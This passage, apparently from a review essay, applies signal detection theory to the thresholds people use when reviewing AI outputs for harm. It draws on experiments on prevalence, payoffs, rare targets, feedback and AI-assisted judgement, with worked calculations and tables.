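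Koß, de la Cuesta-Ferrer and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law*, note that animals can shift their criterion past the optimum when reward probabilities are unequal, whereas people in comparable experiments shift it too little. An explanation of insufficient adjustment must therefore either account for why animals sometimes overshoot or apply only to people.

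### Prevalence has more influence than payoffs

In the dots experiment, people shifted about three quarters of the way to the optimum when the cue changed the odds and about a third of the way when it changed the rewards. *Toward a unified theory of decision criterion learning in perceptual categorization* (Maddox, 2002) similarly concludes that people set nearly optimal criteria when one category is more common but suboptimal ones when the payoffs are unequal, even if the optimal criterion is the same in both cases. Koß and colleagues add that people often shift too little for prevalence as well. According to *I Plan Therefore I Choose*, Mulder and colleagues also found that people judging moving dots responded less to payoffs than to probabilities.

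Payoffs still move the criterion. *Reward expectation yields distinct effects on sensory processing and decision making* varied whether hits or correct rejections earned more at one of two locations. The criterion moved by 0.46 there, compared with 0.07 at the other location, where the payoffs stayed the same. The change in sensitivity did not differ between the locations. People can evidently keep separate thresholds for two places at once, and a reviewer would need a similar ability if missing a threat were worse than missing an insult.

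Kantner and colleagues' experiment is an exception to the pattern. One group of students, who received feedback, did both a payoff task and a task in which 70% of the people were old in some blocks and 30% in others. Their c differed between the two kinds of block by 1.84 when prevalence changed and by 1.92 when the payoffs changed. In another group, which received no feedback, the differences were 0.99 and 1.00. The payoffs should have had somewhat more effect, since a miss was effectively three times as bad as a false alarm and odds of 70 to 30 are only 2.3 to 1. Still, prevalence did not have the clearly larger effect it had in the dots experiment.

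### Earning more or being right

Zheng and colleagues attribute the weak response to rewards to people's desire to answer correctly. Unequal rewards make people choose between earning the most points and giving the most correct answers, whereas after a change in prevalence the same criterion achieves both.

With a d′ of 1.6, roughly that of the participants judging dots for unequal rewards, a neutral criterion gives 79% correct answers and earns 1.58 points per trial. The optimal criterion earns 1.67 points but gives only 74% correct answers. A criterion of c = 0.21, similar to the ones people used, earns 1.63 points with 78% correct. Participants therefore got more than half of the available gain in points while giving up less than one percentage point of accuracy. Their criteria are about what one would expect if they valued being right at 3 points in addition to the reward, which would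 turn rewards of 3 and 1 into 6 and 4.

This explanation can also account for the exception. At a d′ of 0.15, when half the items are old, a neutral criterion gives only 53% correct answers, compared with 50% for giving the same answer every time. A person who values accuracy therefore has little of it to lose by shifting the criterion, and should respond to payoffs much as they respond to prevalence, as Kantner and colleagues' students did.

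But a wish to be right cannot explain why the students also fell so far short when prevalence changed. In blocks where they had seen 70% of the people before, answering "old" every time would have been right 70% of the time, far more often than they could manage by looking for familiar faces. Either they overestimated how well they could recognise people, or they were unwilling to stop trying.

### Reluctance to ignore poor evidence

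Kantner and colleagues favour the second possibility, which goes back to Green and Swets. People may feel that they are not doing the task properly if they give an answer they could have given without looking at the evidence, so they keep using the evidence even when it is almost worthless.

To test this, Kantner and colleagues had students study suspicious people and then go on a "security patrol", deciding whether each person they met was suspicious or innocent. On one kind of patrol, flagged people would only be questioned and searched, and students were told not to miss anyone suspicious. On the other, flagged people would be pursued and probably injured, and students were told not to flag anyone innocent. In the first experiment, students who received no feedback still missed 31% of suspicious people on the first kind of patrol and flagged 39% of innocent people on the second.

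Another experiment removed the evidence. Ninety-one students did two patrols, and before one of them they heard that an equipment failure had prevented them from studying the suspicious people. The instructions added that clothing, skin colour, posture and similar features would not help. Students could therefore base their decisions only on whether the patrol was meant to avoid misses or false alarms. Even so, on this patrol they missed at least 32% of suspicious people when they were supposed to avoid misses, and flagged at least 24% of innocent people when they were supposed to avoid false alarms. At the end, some said they had judged by appearance because they had "nothing else to go on".

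Sixteen students reduced one or both of the forbidden errors to the minimum in the patrol without evidence, compared with two in the ordinary patrol. Thirteen of the sixteen had done the ordinary patrol first, which may have made the missing study phase more obvious to them. Students who started with the patrol without evidence shifted the criterion no more in it than in the ordinary one. People can set extreme criteria, but most don't, even after instructions that leave no other sensible policy.

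Boredom is another possible reason people avoid giving the same answer every time. Kantner and colleagues doubt it, because students with money at stake mixed their answers about as much as those without, and few people would knowingly give up money for variety. Their argument is reasonable, but the sums were small enough that some students might have preferred to relieve their boredom.

Reluctance to ignore evidence explains the large failures at very low d′ better than the modest failures in the dots experiment, where the evidence was good and the optimal strategy did not require ignoring it. It may also explain the behavior of the human participants who had to answer before they had seen anything useful. It suggests that a reviewer of AI outputs who cannot tell whether a technical answer is dangerous might judge it by its tone or vocabulary instead of following a rule such as "flag if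 unsure". No experiment in this section tested this directly.

### Distorted odds and rewards

People may also misjudge the odds and rewards. Ackermann and Landy (2014, *Suboptimal Decision Criteria Are Predicted by Subjectively Weighted Probabilities and Rewards*) used a visual detection task in which they varied how likely a target was to appear at each of two locations and how much a correct answer earned there. Participants spread their answers more evenly over the two locations than they should have.

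The same people had already chosen between gambles with prizes of up to $50. From these choices Ackermann and Landy estimated two curves for each person. One turns a probability p into a subjective weight:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The other turns a reward V into a subjective value:

u(V) = V^α

When γ and α are both 1, there is no distortion. The researchers used the curves to calculate each person's subjective optimum, assuming the person maximised expected value with distorted inputs. People's criteria were not close to this optimum, which suggests that distortion was not the whole explanation.

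The slope of the gain at the neutral point predicted the criteria better. This slope measures how much more a person would earn by moving the criterion slightly away from neutral. People with a steeper slope moved further, and the slope calculated with the distorted probabilities and rewards predicted the criteria better than the slope calculated with the real values. Ackermann and Landy conclude that people estimate how much they could gain by moving the criterion and shift it accordingly, without finding the point where the gain is greatest.

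Such a rule would make people respond too little to changes in signal strength. In the ordinary yes-or-no case with equal spread, halving d′ from 1 to 0.5 doubles the optimal c but makes the slope at the neutral criterion only about 10% steeper, so a person following the slope would barely move the criterion. This fits the pattern of larger shortfalls at low sensitivity.

Distortion alone is less able to explain the contrast between prevalence and payoffs. Ackermann and Landy began their estimation with a γ of 0.5 and an α of 0.65, which they considered reasonable based on a survey of earlier studies. Applied directly to the cues in the dots experiment, these values would shrink odds of 3 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1 and rewards of 3 to 1 to about 2 to 1. People should then respond more to rewards than to odds, the opposite of what Zheng and colleagues found. Different values of γ and α could reverse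 this prediction, so the calculation does not rule out distortion.

Participant selection is a further limitation. The researchers dropped six people after the gambling task because the curves could not describe their choices. One of them had calculated the expected gain of each gamble, and so was perhaps the most likely to set an optimal criterion later.

### Learning from feedback and the matching law

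People might also reach the optimal cutoff if they had enough practice with informative feedback. Maddox and Bohil studied this in *Feedback effects on cost–benefit learning in perceptual categorization* by varying the feedback people received when costs and benefits were unequal, including whether it came immediately or after a delay. Busemeyer and Myung modelled how people fine-tune a cutoff as hill climbing, in which a person changes the cutoff and keeps moving it in directions that increase the payoff.

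A subject who adjusts their criterion step by step toward higher rewards will have trouble finding the optimum if rewards barely change near it. Alves-Pinto and colleagues calculated how their ferrets' rewards changed with the share of "yes" answers, and found that the curve levelled off near the optimum, especially when the tones were faint. A ferret with a slightly wrong criterion would therefore lose too little water to notice. Similarly, in the worked example for the dots experiment, moving from a neutral criterion to the optimal one would have increased earnings by only 6%.

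Feedback clearly helped the students in Kantner and colleagues' payoff task. Their criteria differed between the two kinds of block by 1.6 to 1.9 with feedback and by about 1.0 without it. But even those with feedback were still far from the optimum after 70 trials of each kind. Slow learning also cannot be the only reason for the shortfall in the dots experiment, because participants received no feedback and the cue told them the odds or rewards on every trial.

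Research on animals offers a more exact account of what repeated rewards teach. The matching law, which Richard Herrnstein proposed for choices between two actions, holds that an animal divides its responses in the same proportion as the rewards it receives from them. If 70% of its rewards come from the left key, it presses the left key 70% of the time. Animals often depart from this in regular ways, so researchers use a generalised version:

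log(R₂/R₁) = a × log(F₂/F₁) + log b

R₁ and R₂ are the numbers of times the animal chose each response, and F₁ and F₂ are the numbers of rewards it received for each. The term b is a fixed preference for one response, and a is the animal's sensitivity to reward. When a is below 1, the animal responds less strongly to a difference in rewards than strict matching requires.

The law does not cover cases where the animal is unsure what it has seen. Davison and Tustin extended it by applying the equation to each kind of stimulus separately and adding a term for how easily the animal can tell the stimuli apart. Their version can produce a criterion shift that is either too small or too large. For an animal with a d′ of about 1.5, equally common stimuli, and rewards that are three times as likely for one correct response as for the other, the optimal c is between 0.7 and 0.8 in size. The equations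 put the animal's criterion at about 0.4 if a, its sensitivity to reward, is 0.5, and at about 0.85 if a is 0.8. A difference in sensitivity to reward might therefore explain why people fall short while some animals overshoot, although the source of that difference would remain unexplained.

McCarthy and Davison tested whether animals respond to prevalence or to rewards. Koß and colleagues report that the ratio of responses stayed the same when McCarthy and Davison changed only how often each stimulus appeared and held the ratio of received rewards fixed. In ordinary experiments, prevalence and rewards change together, because a more common stimulus gives more opportunities to earn a reward for the matching response. An apparent response to prevalence may therefore be a response to rewards. For people who find it rewarding to be right, each correct answer could act as a reward.

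Koß and colleagues also built a model that adjusts the criterion after each trial according to the outcome, and the criterion eventually settles where the extended law predicts. The model fitted data from an earlier experiment well. However, it depends on outcomes, so it is of little use for describing a reviewer who never learns whether a flag was correct.

### A criterion that varies between decisions

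Some of the apparent shortfall may be measurement error, because the standard formulas assume that a person keeps the same criterion throughout a block. De la Cuesta-Ferrer, Koß and colleagues (2025), in *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making*, point to growing evidence that the criterion shifts a good deal.

Suppose someone's criterion is optimal on average but varies randomly from trial to trial, with a standard deviation s half that of the evidence. The variation makes the decisions less consistent, which shows up in the formulas as poorer sensitivity. Measured d′ and c both shrink by a factor of √(1 + s²), here 1.12. The researcher calculates the optimum by dividing by d′, so the calculated optimum grows by the same factor. The person therefore appears to reach only 1/(1 + s²), or 80%, of the optimum despite making no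 systematic mistake.

Zheng and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate of how much of the shortfall a varying criterion could explain. Measured d′ was lower when a cue favoured one side than when it was neutral, as a varying criterion would cause. When the expectation cue came first, d′ fell from about 1.77 to 1.45. Enough variation to cause that drop would make a perfectly placed criterion look like 67% of the optimum, and the observed figures were 76% and 70%. When the reward cue came first, d′ fell less, from about 1.76 to 1.60. Enough variation to cause that smaller drop would make a perfectly placed criterion look like 83% of the optimum, but the observed figures were only 28% and 34%.

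On this estimate, variation in the criterion could explain the whole shortfall for odds but only a small part of the shortfall for rewards. The percentages are approximate because the calculation mixes means and medians and assumes that the criterion varies only when a cue favours one side. Zheng and colleagues used a more elaborate model, in which the criterion varies more the further it is from neutral, and found no significant difference in noise between conditions. With at most 150 trials per person in each condition, they could not measure individual noise very precisely. Still, if the noise was similar for odds and rewards, it cannot explain why people responded so much less to rewards than to odds.

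Noise also can't easily explain why some students completely avoided the forbidden errors when they had no evidence. Explaining the dots experiment seems to require both noise and a wish to be right, whereas explaining the patrols requires some reluctance to abandon the evidence. There may be no single cause that applies at every level of sensitivity.

### From laboratory tasks to harm review

Participants in these experiments have advantages that reviewers of AI outputs usually lack. One square certainly has more dots than the other, so the experimenter can tell participants whether they were right after every answer. Reviewers seldom get immediate feedback, and a senior colleague's correction may reflect that colleague's own threshold as much as the truth about an item. Participants also know the payoffs in points or cents, while reviewers have to weigh a privacy intrusion or an unfair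 suspension against possible violence, and may not be told how many times worse one error is than the other.

The effect of larger stakes is hard to predict. Without feedback, students who did both tasks shifted their criterion by 0.90 in the imaginary patrol and 0.95 in the payoff task, so money made little difference. But neither task could harm a real person. Real consequences might make reviewers take the cost ratio more seriously, or make them more afraid of whichever error their employer is likely to notice.

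The stronger influence of prevalence could matter a good deal in harm review, where harmful items are rare and misses may do serious harm. Rarity raises the optimal criterion and the seriousness of misses lowers it, and Locke and Robinson note that the two effects add. In the earlier example, with 2% of items harmful, a k of 20 and a d′ of 2, the optimal c is 0.45. Suppose a reviewer adjusts three quarters as much as they should for prevalence and one third as much for payoffs, as the people judging dots did. Their c will be about 0.97, so they will flag 51% of harmful items instead of 71%, and their decisions will imply a k of about 7 instead of 20.

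So two insufficient adjustments can combine to produce a threshold that is much too high. The example assumes that the reviewer knows the prevalence and that proportions measured at ratios of 3 to 1 also hold at 49 to 1 and 20 to 1, which these experiments did not test.

The first patrol experiment contained a mild version of this conflict. Only 30% of the people were suspicious, but on some patrols students had to avoid missing them. Feedback after each answer, including a reprimand for every miss, raised the miss rate from 31% to about 41%. Kantner and colleagues think the feedback taught students how rare suspicious people were, and that students then guessed "innocent" more often to be right. When the experimenters repeated the task with 50% of the people suspicious, feedback lowered the miss rate. A safety team that told its reviewers about every mistake could likewise end up with more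 misses if most of the items were harmless.

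## Experiments in which the target is rare

Harmful items usually make up a small share of what reviewers read. Targets are also rare when radiologists screen for cancer and officers check airport baggage, appearing in well below 1% of cases, as Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. Laboratory experiments typically put a target in half of the items.

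Psychologists who made targets rare found two opposing effects. People searching images miss a larger share of the targets, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. People sorting items into categories sometimes start to count borderline items as members of a category that has become rare. This is called prevalence-induced concept change, or concept change for short.

### How rarity changes the optimum

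When targets are rare, the optimal threshold can lead a reviewer to miss a larger share of them. The table shows the optimum for a reviewer with a d′ of 2 and a cost ratio of 20.

| Prevalence | Best c | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Probability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.50 | 0.6% | 69% | 4.8% |
| 10% | −0.40 | 8% | 27% | 4.8% |
| 2% | 0.45 | 29% | 7% | 4.8% |

The probability threshold for flagging stays the same, but when harm is rarer, an item must look more suspicious to reach it, so a larger share of harmful items go unflagged.

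When prevalence drops from 50% to 2%, the best c rises by 3.89/d′, where 3.89 is the natural logarithm of 49. The relative weight of misses and false alarms affects where c should start and end, but not how far it should move. Experimenters can therefore check whether people overreact to rarity without knowing how those people weigh the two errors.

An organisation can make this adjustment itself when software applies the cut-off, but people who search by eye have to adjust without a formula. In *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, Scurich, John and Burns use the formula to set a cut-off on airline passengers' risk scores, and they want it to change with the mix of passengers at different times and places.

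### Missed targets in visual search

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) gave the best-known demonstration in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. When they reduced the prevalence of targets from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

WBUR (2011) reports an example that Jeremy Wolfe gave from his laboratory's work on simulated baggage screening. When 20 X-rayed bags that each contain a gun or a knife are in a pile of 40 bags, a typical searcher misses about four of the weapons. When the same 20 bags are in a pile of 1,000, the searcher misses eight or nine.

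The searchers probably adjusted too little to the rarity of the targets, even though their miss rate rose from 20% to about 43%. If d′ stayed the same, that rise means that c increased by 0.65. It should have increased by 1.9 for a searcher with a d′ of 2, and by 1.3 for one with a d′ of 3. These figures are rough, but d′ would have to be about 6 for an increase of 0.65 to be enough.

The searchers may still have missed too many weapons. With a d′ of 2, missing 43% of them at 2% prevalence is optimal only if a missed weapon is about 10 times as bad as a needless bag search. If a miss is much worse than that, the searchers' criterion should have been lower. But in that case, their criterion was even further from the optimum when half of the bags held weapons, so their main failing was giving too little weight to misses at both prevalences.

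Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases were cancers. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* reports that radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the later session. The cancers were the same, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the gap. However, the radiologists may have read more carefully in a test session than on a working day.

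Airport security officers also miss more targets when targets are rare, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. The size of the effect at real checkpoints is harder to establish. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners, but without a comparison at higher prevalence, this figure does not show how many of the misses are due to rarity.

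One kind of target can also be rare in a stream where other targets are common. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may have been harder to recognise. Still, the result suggests that reviewers who see harassment all day could overlook a plan for a weapon.

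Rarity does not always raise the miss rate. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase, even among novices, perhaps because the targets were fairly easy to find.

### Criterion, sensitivity and time spent searching

Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a prevalence of between 1% and 30% with one of about 50%. Lower prevalence raised the criterion by an average of 1.8 between-person standard deviations and had no consistent effect on d′. The average may be too high, because small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, a common sign that small studies with weak results went unpublished. The researchers found about 140 eligible comparisons but could get usable data for fewer than half.

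A higher criterion may not be the only cause of the misses. In 2010, Wolfe and Van Wert proposed that people also give up searching an image sooner when targets are rare. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, had 106 people look for a letter T among Ls and told them after each search whether they were right. When a T was present in 20% of the displays instead of 80%, people missed a larger share of the Ts and spent less time on displays without one. But *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* argues that giving up early does not explain the misses in dynamic search.

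In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared 60 people's searches at prevalences of 10% and 50%, and attributed most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. Lapses can look like a stricter criterion. Suppose that reviewer A, who normally flags 80% of harmful items and 10% of harmless ones, stops paying attention for a fifth of the items and flags none of them. The hit rate falls to 64% and the false-alarm rate to 8%. By the standard formulas, c rises from 0.22 to 0.52, although reviewer A still requires the same evidence when paying attention. But d′ also falls, from 2.12 to 1.76. Since Caruso and colleagues found no consistent fall in d′, lapses are unlikely to account for the whole effect.

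The right remedy depends on why reviewers miss harmful outputs. Telling them to flag on weaker evidence will not help if they stop reading a long conversation before they reach the harmful passage.

### When a rare category widens

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found the opposite. In their first study, 21 students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200. By the last 200, these students were calling some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students who saw a constant share of blue dots did not change their judgments.

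The effect also appeared with more complex judgments. When threatening faces became rare in a series of 800, people judged more of the neutral-looking ones to be threats. Another group reviewed 240 research proposals as if they sat on an ethics board. When unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones. This task is the closest to harm review because it requires people to apply an ethical standard to written material.

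Levari and colleagues tried to prevent the effect in the dots task. It persisted when they told people that blue dots would "definitely decrease", when they asked people to be consistent, and when they paid them for consistency, although the reward was only $10, according to Live Science's *Are These Dots Purple, Blue or Proof That Humans Will Never Be Happy?* An abrupt drop in prevalence had the same effect as a gradual one. When blue dots became more common instead, people called fewer borderline dots blue.

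Concept change moves the criterion in the wrong direction. People who notice that a category has become rarer should raise their criterion, and people who don't notice have no reason to change it. A radiologist should not start calling harmless spots tumours because tumours have become rare, and a reviewer applying a written policy should not flag milder posts because the worst ones have gone. Levari and colleagues point out that a flexible category can be useful in other cases, as when a shopper who finds few yellow bananas starts to accept speckled ones as ripe.

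The yes-or-no answers don't show whether people who rejected more proposals began to require less evidence that a proposal was unethical or changed their idea of what "unethical" means. In a workplace, the first would be a change in the reviewer's threshold and the second a change in how the reviewer understands the policy. A manager might correct the second by showing the reviewer the original examples again.

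One explanation is that people judge each item against the others they have seen recently. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor describe a later experiment by Levari in which the effect shrank or disappeared when the rare category also included more extreme items. They doubt that the effect is universal, however, because other researchers found it in judgments of women's body size but not men's. They also trained a small neural network on a sequence in which one category became rare. It favoured the common category, as people do in the low-prevalence effect. But the network had learned from correct answers, whereas the people in Levari and colleagues' studies got no feedback.

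### Feedback, order and type of item

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) produced both effects with the same dots in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*. They analysed the answers of 51 people, each of whom judged 600 dots with feedback after every answer and 600 without it. In both conditions, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after the first 200. People then called fewer dots blue with feedback and more without it, while their d′ barely changed. In a pilot experiment, the shift with feedback was about twice as large as the opposite shift without it.

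Lyu and colleagues think that people who get no feedback notice that they are saying "no" more often, suspect that they have become too strict, and start saying "yes" to more borderline items. They think that people who get feedback notice their errors instead. Reviewer A makes 10 misses and 5 false alarms if half of 100 items are harmful, but 2 misses and 9 false alarms if only 10 are. A reviewer who saw mostly false alarms would probably conclude that they were flagging too much.

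People also learn from feedback how rare the targets are, and they may learn this in other ways. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) cites several studies in which people who already knew that targets were rare became stricter without any feedback. In the paper's experiment, 25 novices and 21 professionals looked for abnormal blood cells without knowing the prevalence. When it dropped from 50% to 20%, both groups became stricter if they received feedback, though the professionals changed less. Neither group changed significantly without feedback. Professionals who began without feedback were already fairly strict, with a c of 0.37, possibly because they were used to abnormal cells being rare.

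The order of the work matters because people carry a criterion over from one block to the next. In the blood-cell experiment, both groups stayed strict when they moved from a block with feedback and rare targets to one without feedback in which half of the cells were abnormal. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin-lesion judgments, also found that a block of rare targets with feedback made people stricter afterwards. A block of common targets with feedback had the opposite effect, so reviewers who train on a balanced set of examples may flag too readily when they start on a queue with few harmful outputs.

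The type of item probably matters too. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe suggest that concept change is most reliable when there is no clear standard for the right answer, as with shades of blue or the ethics of a proposal. Studies that asked people, without feedback, whether two photographs showed the same person had mixed results. But Cox found signs of concept change when people searched for a T among Ls, a task with a clear right answer. Ninety-eight people did the task without feedback, and lower prevalence increased their false alarms but did not reliably change their misses. If the miss rate did stay the same, d′ must have fallen, so something besides the criterion changed.

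These results suggest conflicting predictions about people who review AI outputs. The lack of immediate feedback and the often unclear line between harmful and harmless favour concept change, but many reviewers know from experience that most items are harmless, which favours a strict criterion. The risk may be greatest after a sudden change. For example, if a company altered the classifier that fills the queue and harmful items became much rarer without the reviewers' knowledge, the reviewers might keep their old criterion or even lower it. The professionals in Caruso and colleagues' meta-analysis were radiologists and security officers, so it offers no direct evidence on how moderators or AI safety staff would respond.

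### Inserted targets and other remedies

Telling people to try harder may not help much. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* argues that searchers have little voluntary control over their response to rarity. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, larger rewards for finding rare targets improved detection, but prevalence had a stronger effect than reward. The experiment with unequal numbers of dots in the previous section showed a similar difference.

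Wolfe's group tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including making them respond more slowly and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one increased detection. In that one, the experimenters interrupted the ordinary work, which had no feedback, with short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they were right. This also led people to raise more false alarms.

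A workplace could instead insert known targets into the ordinary work and give feedback on those alone. Lyu, Levari and colleagues propose this for medical images, since the right answer is available for the inserted cases. They warn that it adds to the workload and that the effects of partial feedback are unknown. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested inserted cases and found they gave no better sensitivity than double screening, in which two people check each image.

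The cost-benefit formula shows how inserting known harmful items might change reviewers' decisions. Suppose that 2% of real items are harmful, d′ is 2, and a reviewer acts as if a miss were only 4 times as bad as a false alarm. The reviewer catches 40% of harmful items and flags 1% of harmless ones. Adding about 90 known harmful items to every 1,000 real ones raises the prevalence in the queue to 10%. If the reviewer adjusts fully and cannot tell which items are inserted, they will treat the real items as if a miss were about 22 times as bad as a false alarm, catching 72% of the harmful ones and flagging 8% of the harmless ones.

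That would be an improvement if the true cost ratio were about 20, but a mistake if it were 4. The same trade-off applies to false feedback, in which experimenters tell people that some of their correct "no" answers were misses. Schwark and colleagues found that this increased both hits and false alarms. Lyu, Levari and colleagues doubt it would keep working once people learned the feedback was unreliable. A company that used it would also be deceiving its reviewers.

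## Experiments in which people check AI outputs

Most participants in the experiments so far judged dots, faces or scans. People who oversee AI systems also have to decide when the evidence of a problem is strong enough to act on. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed using signal detection theory to analyse this oversight.

### Oversight as error detection

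In this framework, the item is an AI system's output, which the reviewer checks for errors. An error can be an inaccuracy, such as a wrong classification, or an unfair result. Langer and colleagues expect features of the task, the system and the person to affect both sensitivity and response bias, their term for the criterion.

A single feature, such as an explanation shown next to an output, could affect either a reviewer's sensitivity or their threshold for flagging. The explanation might raise sensitivity by helping the reviewer spot the mistake. It might also make any output look more convincing, so that the reviewer needs stronger evidence before objecting. Counting the errors that reviewers catch would not separate these effects.

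Langer and colleagues point out that measuring how well people detect unfairness requires a standard of fairness. Suppose a hiring system rejects 60% of women and 50% of men. A reviewer who flags this as unfair is right if the standard is equal rejection rates, but may be wrong if the standard is equal treatment of equally qualified applicants.

Prevalence in this framework is the system's error rate, so the optimal threshold for reporting an error rises as the system improves. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a similar model, in which people have a criterion for rejecting an AI's advice. In that model, a neutral criterion works best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate. When the AI is more accurate, people do better if they lean towards accepting its advice.

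*Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* describes two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI had extracted. The first varied what people learned before the task, and the second varied how the information was presented during it. *How Input Explanation and Bias Forewarning Shape Users’ Overreliance on AI* (Gao, Xu and Liu, 2025) describes a planned experiment on whether explanations and warnings help people detect bias in AI hiring systems. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging an AI assistant that they knew to be right most of the time, and concludes that it is difficult to give such people useful help.

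### Recommendations and the evidence threshold

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) measured both sensitivity and the criterion. They recruited 320 people in the UK and analysed the results from 290. Each person saw sets of 16 words, some of them misleading, and judged whether a particular theme was present. Everyone did ten training trials with feedback and ten test trials without it.

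Benk and Miller randomly assigned people to five conditions. One group had no help. Three groups received a recommendation from GPT-4, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. The fifth group received no recommendation but could explore the evidence and its uncertainties, a design called hypothesis-driven assistance. Everyone in a condition saw the same AI material, which the researchers had calibrated to be 70% accurate.

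People scored a hit when they correctly found a theme, so a higher c means they needed more evidence before saying a theme was present. The table adds each condition's estimated effect to the baseline of 1.16.

| Assistance | Difference in c from no AI | Approximate c |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.16 |
| Recommendation | −0.19 | 0.97 |
| Recommendation with explanation | −0.34 | 0.82 |
| Recommendation with exploration | −0.21 | 0.95 |
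| Exploration without recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) | 1.07 |

All three kinds of recommendation lowered the threshold. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between conditions, though Benk and Miller plot d′ without giving the values. People took an average of 29 seconds per decision with a plain recommendation and 49 seconds with hypothesis-driven assistance.

If d′ were 1, lowering c from 1.16 to 0.82 would raise the hit rate from 25% to 37% and the false-alarm rate from 5% to 9%. Benk and Miller call this shift a "hidden bias" because a measure of overall performance could miss it.

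It is less clear whether the change was harmful, because the experiment had no stated payoffs and therefore no optimal criterion. If themes were present in half of the trials and both errors were equally bad, the best c would have been zero, and the recommendations moved people towards zero. A lower threshold might also benefit reviewers of AI outputs for whom misses are worse than false alarms.

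Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, because knowledge of the task predicted d′ but not the criterion, c. But people with more knowledge could have the same average criterion as others and still respond less to recommendations. Testing this requires comparing how far recommendations shifted the criterion in experts and in novices, preferably with professionals instead of members of the public.

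### Two criteria for the aided reviewer

A recommendation is also evidence, so a reviewer who sees one should not apply the same criterion to every item. Suppose a classifier screens each item first and flags 80% of harmful items and 10% of harmless ones. A flag then multiplies the odds that an item is harmful by eight (0.8/0.1), and the absence of a flag multiplies them by about 0.22 (0.2/0.9).

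The reviewer should combine these new odds with the usual cost-benefit rule. If H and F are the classifier's hit and false-alarm rates and β is the optimal likelihood ratio without it, the two new optima are

β after a flag = β × F/H

β after no flag = β × (1 − F)/(1 − H)

The table applies this to the earlier example, in which 2% of items are harmful, a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and the reviewer's d′ is 2.

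| | Chance of harm before reading | Best β | Best c | Reviewer's hit rate | Reviewer's false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 2% | 2.45 | 0.45 | 71% | 7% |
| Classifier flagged the item | 14% | 0.31 | −0.59 | 94% | 34% |
| Classifier did not flag it | 0.5% | 11.0 | 1.20 | 42% | 1% |

A classifier flag justifies a lower criterion because the reviewer then needs less further evidence to reach the 4.8% probability threshold. Using both criteria, the reviewer catches 84% of all harmful items and flags 4.7% of harmless ones. Over 10,000 items, the total loss is about 1,100 units, compared with 1,885 for the reviewer alone and 1,780 for acting on every classifier flag.

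Meyer and Kuchar (2020) explain in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* that the optimal difference between the two criteria, measured in ln β, depends only on the aid. In the example, β should be 36 times higher for items that the classifier passed than for items it flagged, whatever the prevalence or the relative severity of the two errors. Researchers can therefore test whether people give an aid the right weight without knowing how they value each error.

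Meyer and Kuchar also calculated how much an aid can help. If the person has sensitivity d′ᴴ and the aid d′ᴬ, the best combined sensitivity is approximately

d′ = √(d′ᴴ² + d′ᴬ² − 0.3 × d′ᴴ × d′ᴬ)

Combining a person with an aid helps most when the two are similarly good at detection. If each has a d′ of 1, together they can reach about 1.3. If the person has a d′ of 1 and the aid has a d′ of 0.5, the total is only 1.08, and if the aid has a d′ of 2, the total is only 2.06. These figures assume that the person and the aid make independent errors. The gain will be smaller if, for example, unfamiliar slang leads both to make the same mistake.

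Using two criteria could also explain part of Benk and Miller's result. For example, a person might have a d′ of 1 and an unaided c of 1.16. If they made the best use of a recommendation that was 70% accurate for both kinds of item, their c over all trials would fall to 0.85, even though they would still require the same probability before saying that a theme is present. Their overall d′ would also rise to 1.3, but Benk and Miller found no significant effect on d′. Reporting c separately for "present" and "absent" recommendations would help distinguish a sensible use of advice from a lower standard of evidence.

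### How much weight people give an aid

Meyer and Kuchar review experiments in which people used two criteria but usually kept them too close together. In an early study by Ingleby, people listened for a sound while a light indicated whether one was likely. They gave the light too little weight except when it was highly reliable. In another, by Murrell, people searched for a longer line among 16 and benefited from a cue only when it indicated where to look. In later studies with simulated factory inspections, people also adjusted to the quality of a warning, but not enough. Experiments on payoffs and prevalence have found the same insufficient adjustment.

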